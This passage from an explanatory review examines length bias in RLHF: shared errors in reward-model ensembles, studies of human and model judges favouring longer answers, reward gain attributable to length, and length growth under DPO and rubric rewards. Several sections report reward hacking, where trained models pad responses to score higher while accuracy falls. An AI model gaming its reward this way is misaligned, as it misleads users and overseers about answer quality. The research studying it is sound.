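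The exceptions suggest that the task matters. GPT-4 labelled several of the datasets that Dong and colleagues list, but chosen responses are 32% longer than rejected ones in UltraFeedback, 5% shorter in UltraInteract, 13% shorter in Capybara and 37% shorter in OpenOrca. UltraInteract pairs correct with incorrect solutions to reasoning problems, where extra text is less likely to help. If the same judge can appear to favour long responses in one dataset and short ones in another, a difference between two human datasets need not mean that their raters had different preferences.

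### Why averaging reward models can't remove a shared error

Reward models aren't all independent of each other either, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Hu and colleagues had ten public reward models score concise, ordinary and detailed answers from GPT-4. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. However, two of the models were trained on the same three datasets, and another two belong to a single series by the same developer.

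Developers sometimes combine several reward models into an ensemble, hoping that their errors will cancel out. Whether this works depends on the kind of error. Suppose that reward model m gives a response the score

r_m = r* + b + e_m

where r* is the score the response deserves, b is an error that all the models share, and e_m is an error peculiar to model m. The average of five models is

r* + b + (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ + e₅) / 5

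If the individual errors are independent and equally large, averaging cuts their variance to a fifth but leaves the shared error b unchanged. Some ensembles also subtract a penalty when the models disagree, but b causes no disagreement, so the penalty doesn't correct for it either.

For *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) at Google trained the same language model from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of training text. They then trained five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size. The tasks included OpenAI's Reddit summaries and the helpful part of HH-RLHF.

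The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more when picking the best of many responses. Given 16 candidates, two reward models built on different copies of the language model picked different winners more than half the time. Errors specific to one model were therefore common, and averaging should reduce them.

It did help. The researchers generated many summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score. They measured how often that summary beat one from the SFT model:

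| Reward model used to choose the summary | Win rate against the SFT model |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Average of five models built on the same copy | 87.3% |
| Average of five models built on different copies | 90.0% |

Using different copies gave a larger gain, presumably because their errors overlapped less. But the larger reward model that picked the winning summaries was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the errors. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using an LLM judge that had not been trained on that data, Google's PaLM 2. The ensembles again did better than single models. These win rates aren't adjusted for length, however, and an LLM judge may favour longer responses.

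Chosen summaries in the preference data were only slightly longer than rejected ones, but RLHF with an ensemble of five reward models, built on different copies of the base model, doubled the average summary length. RLHF with any one of the five also made summaries much longer. All five had learned to associate length with a high score, so averaging their scores did not remove the association.

Eisenstein and colleagues found other shared errors. In the helpfulness task, about 8% of both chosen and rejected responses were formatted as lists, so the raters showed no obvious preference for lists. Yet after RLHF with the ensemble, about half of the responses were lists. In a third task, which rewarded summaries for being factually consistent with the source, every reward model pushed the summaries to be shorter and leave out numbers.

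The researchers suggest that ensembles are good at detecting uncertainty near their training examples, but not far from them. The preference data contains many pairs in which one summary is a little longer than the other, but none of the much longer summaries that RLHF eventually produces. All five reward models may extend the pattern they learned from shorter summaries in the same way, so their scores would agree even at lengths the training data doesn't cover.

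Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, were more optimistic about ensembles. They used a large "gold" reward model instead of human raters to label the training data and judge the results. A preference for length in the gold model would therefore count as part of the true reward, so the experiment can't detect a length bias that comes from the labels. Later methods, some of which *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews, reduce the computing resources ensembles need by sharing most parameters among the members or averaging the members' parameters. Eisenstein and colleagues note that such work had until then used members built on a single pretrained model, which gave the least diversity in their own tests.

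### Would developers with different data make the same error?

The Google experiments don't answer this question, because within each task all 25 reward models learned from the same preference data and the same collection of web text. Rival developers hire different raters, write different guidelines and start from different language models, so their reward models should share fewer errors than those in Google's ensembles.

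Anthropic came slightly closer to testing separate data. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, it split its preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one for RLHF and the other to check the result. Both models' scores rose, but the gap between them grew as the language model moved further from its starting point. The second reward model could therefore detect some errors specific to the first, but not a preference for length present in both halves, since the same project had collected them.

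Separate datasets could still share a bias if raters in each favoured longer responses. Dong and colleagues compared their own reward model with UltraRM-13B, which was trained on HH-RLHF, SHP, UltraFeedback and OpenAI's summaries. These four datasets have different writers and judges, but chosen responses are longer on average in all of them. The researchers' own model was also trained on four other datasets, in which chosen responses are shorter. UltraRM-13B's scores had an average correlation of 0.19 with length, compared with 0.06 for the researchers' model. The language model further trained with UltraRM-13B also wrote responses about 14% longer than the one further trained with their model.

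This suggests that a developer gains less from adding another dataset that favors longer responses than from adding one that favors shorter responses. The comparison isn't a clean test, because the two reward models also started from different language models, and UltraRM-13B's was older. A better experiment would train three otherwise identical reward models, one each on WebGPT, SHP and HelpSteer, run RLHF with one of them, and check whether the other two also gave higher scores to the longer responses that resulted.

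## Do longer responses win because they are better?

Longer responses win partly because they are better. They often contain more useful information, and judges can prefer shorter ones when the extra text adds nothing. But crowdworkers in one experiment rated long answers with serious factual errors above short correct ones. The studies that come closest to settling the question don't show how much of the preference comes from better content and how much from length itself, because none asked people to compare the same content at different lengths.

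### What would an experiment need?

Longer responses may win because they tell the reader more, or because raters use length as a shortcut for judging quality. The two explanations can be distinguished only when the extra words add no information, since a preference for the longer response would then suggest that raters are using the shortcut.

An experiment could give judges two versions of a response with the same facts, advice and mistakes, one much longer than the other. If judges care about information, the longer version should win half the time or less, since it takes longer to read. If they use length as a shortcut, it should win more than half the time. A thousand comparisons would be enough to distinguish a 55% win rate from an even split, because the standard error would be about 1.6 percentage points.

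The judges would also need to be able to check the content. A judge who can't tell true details from false ones may choose the longer response because it seems more informative. This mistake about content produces the same label as a preference for length itself.

Finally, the experiment would need pairs of equal length that differ in content, to distinguish an unbiased judge from one who chooses at random, since neither would show a length bias. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) uses a similar design to test language models as judges of scientific ideas. It measures how much a judge's score changes when only the style changes, whether the judge recognizes stronger substance, and whether the judge prefers a strong idea in plain language or a weak one written persuasively. The same design with human judges, and with length as the only difference in style, would separate the two explanations.

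### Repetition and extra information with GPT-4 as the judge

Hu and colleagues, who also surveyed the 14 preference datasets, divide the quality of a response into two parts:

Q(x, y) ∝ D(x, y) + H(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and Q is the response's quality according to a particular judge. D is desirability, which doesn't depend on length and covers properties such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxic language. H is information mass, the amount of information in the response, which usually grows with length. The researchers estimate H using conditional entropy.

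They tested the idea on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses with those of a baseline model. GPT-4 wrote the responses, served as the baseline and picked the winners. It preferred an ordinary response to the same response pasted three times. Responses that GPT-4 had filled with broad, unrelated details did much worse than ordinary ones, although the two kinds had similar entropy.

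Like the ideal experiment, the repetition test changes length while holding content fixed. But a response that appears three times looks like a malfunction, so a judge might reject it and still be misled by padding that rephrases each point. Another limitation is that the judge was a model, as in the repetition test by Stiennon and colleagues.

Hu and colleagues next asked GPT-4 to answer the same prompts within five ranges of length. The baseline responses, which had no length limit, averaged 364 words:

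| Permitted length in words | Mean length in words | Win rate against the baseline | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 0.506 |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 0.576 |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 0.605 |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 0.622 |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 0.635 |

Responses in the second range were almost as long as the baseline's and won almost half the time, so the word limit itself seems to have done little harm. GPT-4 strongly preferred longer responses up to about 700 words. Beyond that, the win rate fell slightly even though entropy kept rising.

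Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to lower desirability, since very long responses can become less consistent. That is plausible, but they didn't measure desirability separately in this test, and without that the same explanation could account for any drop. The rise up to 700 words doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either. GPT-4 wrote new text for each range, so the longer responses contained more material as well as more words.

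People showed a similar preference when 25 researchers and professionals from the technology industry compared some of the responses. Concise responses won 10.8% of comparisons with the baseline, while detailed ones won 61.6%. The detailed responses won 56.0% against responses in the same range of length, so about half of their lead disappeared. This doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the responses of similar length probably also contained more information than the baseline.

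Human raters' preference for longer responses also seems to have limits. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation with responses of up to 300 words, both human raters and LLM judges slightly favoured the longer response, humans a little more so. The preference grew with the difference in length but weakened once the difference exceeded 100 words. The researchers suspect that the longest responses contained gibberish, because the models were weak in some of the languages. If so, raters noticed when the extra text was bad and did not judge by length alone.

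### Does length still count after accounting for content?

Chatbot Arena's style control adjusts for length and formatting but not for how informative or correct a response is. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried to account for these too in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*. For roughly 5,200 Arena conversations in which the user had picked a winner, they compared the two responses on 29 properties, including length, richness of information, clarity and the number of minor, moderate and severe errors. GPT-4-Turbo rated most of the properties, and a program counted the words.

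For each property, the response that did better received +1 and the other −1, or both received 0 if they were equal. Length counted only when the shorter response had fewer than 70% as many words as the longer one. The researchers then fitted a regression like the one used for style control, with a weight for each property. A property's weight determines how often a response wins if it does better on that property and equally well on the other 28.

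Length still carried substantial weight in some kinds of conversation. It was the most important property to users in small talk and questions of value, second in questions about knowledge and requests for advice, and third in programming. In requests for advice, only richness of information ranked higher. Length was not among the top three in the other seven categories, which included exam questions, creative writing and everyday tasks such as planning.

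These weights don't prove that users valued length itself. GPT-4-Turbo rated richness of information on a scale from 0 to 3, so two responses could both score 2 even if one contained twice as many useful facts. If that one was also longer, the regression would attribute its advantage to length. A finer measure of information might reduce the weight on length.

The same regression suggests that users often overlook errors. Other things being equal, users preferred the response with fewer severe errors 62.9% of the time on average, while GPT-4-Turbo preferred it 76.2% of the time. Users preferred the response with fewer moderate errors only 52.5% of the time, and the one with fewer minor errors 49.0% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo also identified the errors, so its choices could be expected to match them better than users' choices did. Four of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with 85%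 of the errors it had flagged.

Users sometimes choose the shorter response when the longer one is flawed. One user asked for a Saturday itinerary in Paris with vegan meals and no museums. The 346-word response included a museum, recommended dinner twice and broke off in the middle of its closing note. It scored higher for richness of information, but the user chose the 102-word response. Li and colleagues use this pair to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often users notice such flaws.

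### Long wrong answers against short correct ones

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) deliberately introduced errors into answers, so they knew which ones were wrong. They chose 40 questions that the general public could understand and had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each, six of about 100 words and six of about 50. At each length, one answer was correct, three contained factual errors of varying number and severity, and two contained spelling or grammar mistakes. Wu and Aji reviewed the answers by hand and edited those that didn't follow the plan.

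Some of the major errors were obvious. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix and "Floga", a combination of yoga and playing the flute.

The researchers recruited 377 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. These crowdworkers judged 5,280 comparisons and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting each choice. Twenty experts judged a sample of 200 comparisons. The experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but weren't necessarily specialists in the questions' subjects.

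The results are Elo ratings:

| Answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major errors, 50 words | 937 | 832 |

Crowdworkers rated the long answer with several major errors 55 points above the short correct answer, which corresponds to winning about 58% of the time. Experts rated the short correct answer higher, and their ratings imply that it would win about 69% of the time. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points among crowdworkers and 133 among experts. Adding several major errors to the long answer lowered its rating by 66 points among crowdworkers and 270 among experts. The experts therefore had a similar preference for the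 longer correct answer but penalized errors far more heavily.

The expert ratings are rough. Each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 comparisons, so a rating could easily be off by 50 points or more. The crowdworkers' ratings are based on about 880 comparisons per kind of answer, but crowdworkers and experts hardly agreed on individual comparisons. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.08, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

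This experiment doesn't hold content constant, since a correct answer of 100 words normally contains more information than one of 50. Preferring the longer correct answer is therefore no sign of bias. Even the crowdworkers' preference for long answers with major errors could reflect a desire for information, since the longer answer would have seemed more useful if they believed the false details. Their mistake would then be failing to check facts, and they might judge length sensibly once someone had marked the errors.

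Wu and Aji's accuracy ratings are harder to explain this way. They asked raters to judge accuracy, defined as factual correctness and logical consistency, separately from helpfulness and language. Neither the long nor the short correct answer contained errors, so their accuracy ratings should have been similar. Yet crowdworkers rated the long one 93 points higher and experts rated it 140 points higher, equivalent to win rates of about 63% and 69%.

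Longer answers probably seemed more trustworthy to raters, though raters may have counted missing details as inaccuracy. This is the best evidence here that raters used length as a shortcut for judging accuracy, particularly the crowdworkers, whose ratings are more precise. Rating each criterion separately also didn't make the crowdworkers better at recognizing errors. For accuracy, they rated a short answer with major errors at 955, almost the same as the short correct answer at 963.

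### Do clinicians choose longer answers that are no safer?

*Preferred, Not Safer* comes closest to using judges who can check the content. More than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries compared 13 language models' responses to clinical questions without knowing which model wrote each one. They also scored each response from −2 to +2 on criteria including accuracy and harmlessness, with negative scores marking clinically significant problems. The clinicians cast 26,804 votes, and the winning responses were longer on average.

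The researchers argue that preference is a poor guide to safety. One of their main results concerns 5,168 comparisons in which the same clinician chose a response and scored both. The chosen response was no more harmless than the rejected one in 46.0% of cases and no more accurate in 39.0%. But most of these cases were ties:

| Chosen response compared with the rejected one | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
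|---|---|---|
| Better | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| Equal | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Worse | 4.0% | 2.1% |

When a clinician gave the two responses different harmlessness scores, they had chosen the one they rated safer about 93% of the time. When the accuracy scores differed, they had chosen the one they rated more accurate about 97% of the time. The scores may exaggerate this agreement, because someone who has just chosen a response may score it more generously on everything else.

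Long responses were also more likely to have problems. Clinicians gave them negative scores for accuracy 49.6% of the time, compared with 24.1% for short ones, and the gap for harmlessness was similar. These figures don't establish that clinicians chose length over safety, because they pool responses to different cases. Responses to long case descriptions also had higher failure rates, at 38.7% for accuracy compared with 23.7% for short descriptions, and difficult cases may call for long answers. The longer response could therefore be the safer one in most pairs, even if long responses fail more often overall.

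The researchers also tested how well different groups of features predicted the votes. Accuracy and harmlessness gave a pseudo-R² of 0.551, a measure of fit on which 0 means no improvement over guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. What the researchers call surface features did slightly better, at 0.588, but this group combines length with the clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness. Completeness is not really a surface feature, because a complete answer may mention a warning sign or a drug interaction that a shorter one omits. The two groups also overlap considerably, since all the features together reached only 0.731.

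*Preferred, Not Safer* doesn't report the effect of length on preference after controlling for safety and completeness, so the longer responses may have won because they covered more. In 19.8% of the comparisons, the chosen response had no advantage on any of the safety criteria, which included clinical reasoning and the handling of uncertainty when clinicians had scored them. Something else must have decided those votes, but it could have been clearer writing as easily as length.

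## How much of the reward gained in RLHF comes from length?

Singhal and colleagues found that length accounted for between about half and nearly all of the reward gained in their experiments. They ran PPO on three datasets and compared the rewards of responses of similar length from before and after training. With length held roughly equal, 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, 27% on a synthetic dataset called RLCD, and 53% on Stack Exchange. These figures come from 7-billion-parameter models trained with 2023 methods. Responses still grow longer in many newer training runs, but at least one recent study found large improvements that depended little on length.

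### The three training runs

Singhal and colleagues started from SFT models based on Llama-7B, a language model from Meta. For each dataset, they trained a reward model and then ran PPO, usually for 150 to 200 steps. To save memory, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

Unlike WebGPT and Stack Exchange, RLCD has no raters. Its creators took requests from Anthropic's conversations and had a language model write a good and a bad response to each, for example by adding "generate unhelpful outputs" to the prompt for the bad one. The response meant to be good counts as chosen. Responses in the 40,000 pairs that the researchers used average only 45 tokens, but RLCD still has a stronger length preference than either human dataset. This suggests that a language model writes more when prompted to be helpful.

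One WebGPT question asks which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. The SFT model wrongly answers "paper cups and plastic cups". After PPO, the model correctly chooses iron nails and aluminium nails, then continues for about 150 words, explaining among other things why a magnet can't separate sand from salt. The new answer is longer and better, so a higher reward could reflect either change.

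### Comparing responses of equal length

To separate the two, the researchers sorted responses into bands 20 tokens wide. Within each band, they subtracted the average reward of the SFT model's responses from that of the PPO model's. They then averaged these differences across bands, giving more weight to bands with more responses. The result is the non-length reward gain (NRG):

NRG = Σ w_b · (average reward after PPO in band b − average reward before PPO in band b)

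Here w_b is band b's share of all responses, counting both models.

For example, suppose there are only two length bands, and before training short responses score 0 and long ones score 1. The SFT model writes long responses 20% of the time, so its average reward is 0.20. After PPO, 80% of responses are long, and responses in each band score 0.05 higher than before. The new average is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 1.05 = 0.85, a gain of 0.65. NRG is only 0.05, or about 8% of that gain. The other 0.60 comes from the shift towards long responses.

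The researchers found these values:

| Dataset | Mean length before and after PPO, in tokens | Reward gain | NRG | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |

The WebGPT share is less certain than it looks because a length band counts in the comparison only if both models wrote responses of that length. On WebGPT and Stack Exchange, the two models' lengths hardly overlapped. The researchers therefore repeated the runs with a stronger penalty for moving away from the SFT model (β = 0.12 instead of 0.04). This kept the average WebGPT answer to 120 tokens, much closer to the SFT model's 100. The share of the reward gain not due to length was then 15.1% on WebGPT, 56.5% on Stack Exchange and 19.1% on RLCD. The total gain on WebGPT was only 0.20, so the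 part not due to length was about 0.03.

### Why was Stack Exchange different?

Singhal and colleagues give two possible reasons why length accounts for less of the reward gain on Stack Exchange. The SFT model's answers already averaged 203 tokens, and the limit was about 256, so PPO had little room to raise the reward by lengthening them. Technical answers may also differ in more ways that a reward model can learn to recognize.

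If the limit is the main reason, length would account for more of the gain with a higher limit. The researchers report that the model tended to write endlessly long answers after PPO, even though they had doubled the usual limit for this dataset. The 53.4% therefore depends partly on where they set the limit, and a reward model trained on votes may not favor length any less.

### What counts as length in this calculation?

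Like the regression for OpenAI's summaries, NRG treats every difference between longer and shorter responses as an effect of length, including differences in content. A 160-word explanation of magnets falls into a different band from a five-word answer, so none of the reward for the explanation counts towards NRG. The 98% on WebGPT therefore doesn't estimate how much reward PPO gained through padding.

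NRG can also rise without any improvement in quality. It would rise if PPO taught the model to use bullet points or sound more confident, as long as the reward model scored those features higher. A low NRG shows only that PPO raised the reward mostly by making responses longer.

### Training on length alone

In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that considers only length:

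R(y) = 1 − | length of y / L − 1 |

L is a target length. A response of exactly L tokens gets a reward of 1, and a response half as long gets 0.5. The researchers set the target at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack Exchange and 120 for RLCD. They also tried the formula without the KL penalty, and a much simpler method in which they generated eight responses with the SFT model and kept the longest.

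They compared each method with the SFT model on 500 prompts. The judge was AlpacaFarm, a system that imitates human raters by asking several OpenAI models to choose between two responses. The table shows win rates against the SFT model, with mean length in tokens in brackets:

| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
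| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length formula, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT responses | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The standard error of each win rate is about 2 percentage points, so the first two methods are too close to tell apart. Training on length alone gave about the same improvement as training with a reward model learned from thousands of preference pairs. On WebGPT, its answers were also about half as long, which suggests that the additional 112 tokens from ordinary PPO helped little.

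The LLM judge did not simply reward length, although such judges often favour longer responses and so could favour any method that adds length. On WebGPT and RLCD, choosing the longest of eight responses produced longer answers than the length formula, but the judge rated them lower. The length formula also did worse on these two datasets without the KL penalty, even though its responses were longer.

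The researchers suspect that the KL penalty explains the difference between PPO and choosing the longest of eight responses. Repetitive or broken text is improbable under the SFT model, so PPO penalizes it heavily, and adding description or explanation may be the way to write more that incurs the least penalty. They did not test this directly. No KL penalty applies when choosing the longest of eight responses, and the longest may be the one in which the model rambled or failed to stop. PPO can instead change how the model answers from the first sentence.

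The length formula benefited from human judgment, because the researchers chose target lengths they had found to work without making responses too long. The SFT models' answers were also short, averaging 59 tokens on RLCD, so longer answers could probably add something useful. The experiment therefore doesn't suggest that a length formula would improve a model whose answers are already thorough. It does show that a higher win rate is weak evidence that the language model has learned anything subtler from the reward model than to write more.

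### Why reward models learn length first

Singhal and colleagues found that reward models trained on WebGPT, Stack Exchange and RLCD were all confident mainly when they scored the longer answer higher. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT, the dataset with the lowest NRG.

On Stack Exchange and RLCD, the reward model learned to confidently identify the chosen response in some pairs. On WebGPT, it made few confident predictions, and they were wrong about as often as right. The researchers conclude that a strong length bias emerges when a reward model can't find clear patterns in most of its training data.

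They then removed parts of the data to see which pairs were responsible. When they left out the large group of pairs the model was unsure about, the few that remained were enough to teach a new reward model the link with length, and it showed the same overall pattern. When they instead removed the easiest pairs from RLCD, the new reward model became less confident overall and began to resemble the one for WebGPT.

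The way a reward model learns also gives length an advantage. At the start of training, the model assigns both responses in each pair about the same chance of winning, so every pair has a similar influence on its scores. The two responses almost always differ in length, and in all three datasets the longer one wins more often than not. Together, the pairs therefore steadily push the model towards scoring longer responses higher. By contrast, only a few pairs depend on whether an answer gives the correct cause of a disease, and the model needs medical knowledge to detect this. This is a general argument, and the paper doesn't test it.

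A larger model might learn more difficult patterns, so the researchers also trained reward models with 13 billion parameters. These were only slightly more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter ones.

### How a slight preference becomes a large increase

RLHF balances reward against the KL penalty, and this problem has an exact solution, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use to analyse how biases spread:

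π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The best possible model gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the SFT model times exp(reward/β). Because β is small, small differences in reward have large effects. If β is 0.05 and one response scores 0.1 higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4.

The effect on length is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that the SFT model's response lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50 tokens, and that the reward rises by 0.002 for each additional token. With β at 0.05, the mean length under the best possible model increases by

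0.002 × 50² / 0.05 = 100 tokens

This raises the average reward by 0.2 and the KL penalty by 0.1, for a net gain of 0.1. Yet the length preference would be barely noticeable in the data. If raters compared pairs of the SFT model's responses and chose according to these rewards, the longer response would win about 53% of the time, and chosen responses would be only 5 tokens longer on average than rejected ones.

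In this example, the increase in length equals the gap in mean length divided by β, so with a β of 0.05, a gap of 5 tokens becomes an increase of 100. With the β of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, the increase would be 125.

A large increase in length doesn't prove a length bias. If raters reward only useful facts, and responses with more facts are longer, the best possible model will also write longer responses. As long as lengths and rewards are jointly normal, the same division by β gives the size of the increase.

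Real training differs from this illustration. Developers stop PPO before it reaches the best possible model, length limits cut responses off, and the reward may stop increasing with length once responses become very long. The scale of the reward also matters because, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair the same way but lead to responses of different lengths, because one separates the scores more widely.

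### The same growth under DPO

DPO aims for the same optimal model as PPO and also lengthens responses. When Singhal and colleagues used DPO on their three datasets, mean length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. All three increases were smaller than with PPO.

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, studied the problem with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. They used HH-RLHF and OpenAI's Reddit summaries, in which chosen responses are only slightly longer than rejected ones:

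| Dataset | Mean length of chosen responses, in tokens | Mean length of rejected responses, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 79.6 | 75.7 |
| Reddit summaries | 37.9 | 35.2 |

After DPO, the model's responses were about twice as long as those in the data. Lower values of β led to longer responses, as the formula predicts. At a β of 0.1, dividing the gaps in the table by β gives predicted increases of 39 tokens for HH-RLHF and 27 for the summaries. The actual increases were larger, but of the same order of magnitude.

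The difference may be partly due to how DPO scores unfamiliar responses. Park and colleagues found that DPO's implicit reward, which replaces a reward model's score, had little or no correlation with length on the responses in the datasets. But on the trained model's own responses, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward. A developer who checked only the original preference pairs could therefore miss the correlation. Google's ensembles of reward models had a similar weakness.

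On HH-RLHF, DPO made responses almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first 10% of a pass through the data. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at about the same point, while length kept increasing. Park and colleagues suspect that DPO quickly exploits length and then fails to learn more complex features of good responses.

In one extreme example, from a conversation about moving house with a rented U-Haul truck, the user asks whether anyone can drive one. The SFT model answers "No." After DPO, the model writes about 120 words, including a suggestion to buy a driver's manual on Amazon and a claim that renting a truck reduces plastic packaging. The added text is clearly padding, but the researchers chose the example to show DPO at a disadvantage, so it isn't typical.

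DPO doesn't always lengthen responses this much. When Park and colleagues trained Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, on UltraFeedback, the mean length rose only from 252 to 276 tokens, even though the gap in length between chosen and rejected responses is far larger in UltraFeedback than in HH-RLHF. NVIDIA's DPO run on HelpSteer2 even made responses shorter. Across different models and datasets, the length gap in the data is a poor predictor of how much DPO changes response length, even if the formula predicts the right direction.

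### Responses also grow when a checklist supplies the reward

Some developers now replace the reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. A medical rubric might require a response to list at least three symptoms and advise the user to see a doctor. A language model called the verifier checks each criterion, and the reward is

total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

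In rubric-based reinforcement learning, no rater compares two responses, so a human preference for length can't enter the reward directly. Responses still became much longer when *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way, using the GRPO algorithm. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, responses grew to 4.1 times their original length on medical prompts and 2.4 times on science prompts. With a more accurate verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, they grew to 2.8 and 1.6 times.

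The researchers suggest that the design of the rubrics encourages this. Criteria that require specific content, such as a fact or a disclaimer, made up 90.2% of the total weight, while criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%. Adding text can therefore satisfy another requirement and seldom lowers the score. As training progressed, scores on the criteria requiring content had a correlation of 0.53 with length among responses to the same prompt, while scores on the criteria penalizing content had almost none.

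The longer responses scored better on the rubric but worse overall. In the medical run with the accurate verifier, three leading language models rated the trained model better on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but rated the original model better on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

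This result depends partly on the judges' instructions. When judging without the rubric, the judges had to rate conciseness and count false claims, and the prompt told them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Human users might be more forgiving. The researchers also present the link between rubric design and length as a correlation, since they didn't train a model on rubrics with more penalties.

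On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, responses grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. The judges without a rubric were also less one-sided, preferring the original model in 407 (57%) of the 718 comparisons that had a clear winner under both methods.

*QUBRIC* (2026) reports similar growth in another rubric experiment. Responses grew 56%, from about 14,000 to 22,000 characters, and contained 114% more hedging language. The paper attributes this to padding. About two thirds of the rubric criteria were for specific facts, so these rubrics also mostly rewarded the model for including information.

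### Do newer RLHF runs depend on length as much?

Singhal and colleagues' experiments have clear limits. Their models were small even for 2023, they used an LLM judge instead of human evaluators, and their WebGPT reward model predicted raters' choices only modestly better than chance. With a better reward model, PPO might improve more than just length.

Newer experiments still report large increases in length. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), PPO responses approached the maximum length that the model could generate. The same happened with one kind of reward model ensemble, while a more conservative ensemble kept responses shorter. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), GRPO with a reward model doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's responses on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.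 Adjusting the reward for length kept responses at 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Most of the improvement, as measured by the benchmark's judge, therefore didn't require longer responses.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, provide the strongest evidence that RLHF can improve more than length. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO in several ways. One run used chat prompts and a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. Another used mathematics problems and a program that checked only the final answer, so its reward could not favour long or well-formatted text directly. On Arena-Hard, the results were:

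| Training | Median length in tokens | Win rate | Win rate with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts, reward model | 970 | 79.4% | 77.0% |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 734 | 64.2% | 62.8% |

The chat run led by 15.2 percentage points before style control and 14.2 points afterwards, so length and formatting explain only about one point of the lead. In WebGPT, by contrast, almost all of the reward gain disappeared at equal length.

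The two results don't directly contradict each other, however, because Yin and colleagues compared the win rates of two trained models, while NRG is based on rewards before and after training. Yin and colleagues also started from a model without supervised fine-tuning for chat, which left more room for improvement. Their judge was again a language model, and style control removes only the average association between style and winning.

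Their runs also had no KL penalty (β = 0). Under the formula for the best possible model, length would then grow without limit if each additional token earned more reward. Yet only 1.4% of the chat run's responses reached the 4,096-token limit on Arena-Hard. Training may have ended before length could grow that far, or the reward model may have stopped favouring longer responses at some point. The second explanation would fit Fein and colleagues' finding that several recent reward models penalize wordy answers to mathematics problems.

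Response length depended on the training prompts as well as the reward model. With the same reward model, the median response on AlpacaEval was 400 tokens long after training on mathematics, 528 after training on questions from many subjects and 729 after training on chat prompts.

RLHF sometimes lengthens text that the reward model doesn't score. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its models, describes a rapid increase in length during RLHF, mostly in the reasoning trace, the text that the model writes before its final answer. The reward model scored only the final answer, so a preference for longer answers can't directly explain the longer traces. The algorithm can also contribute to growth in length. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the formula that GRPO optimizes is itself biased toward certain lengths, separately from the reward. To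 measure how much of a newer model's growth comes from its reward model, researchers would need to hold the algorithm and the training prompts fixed and change only the reward.

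## What did length-controlled AlpacaEval reveal?

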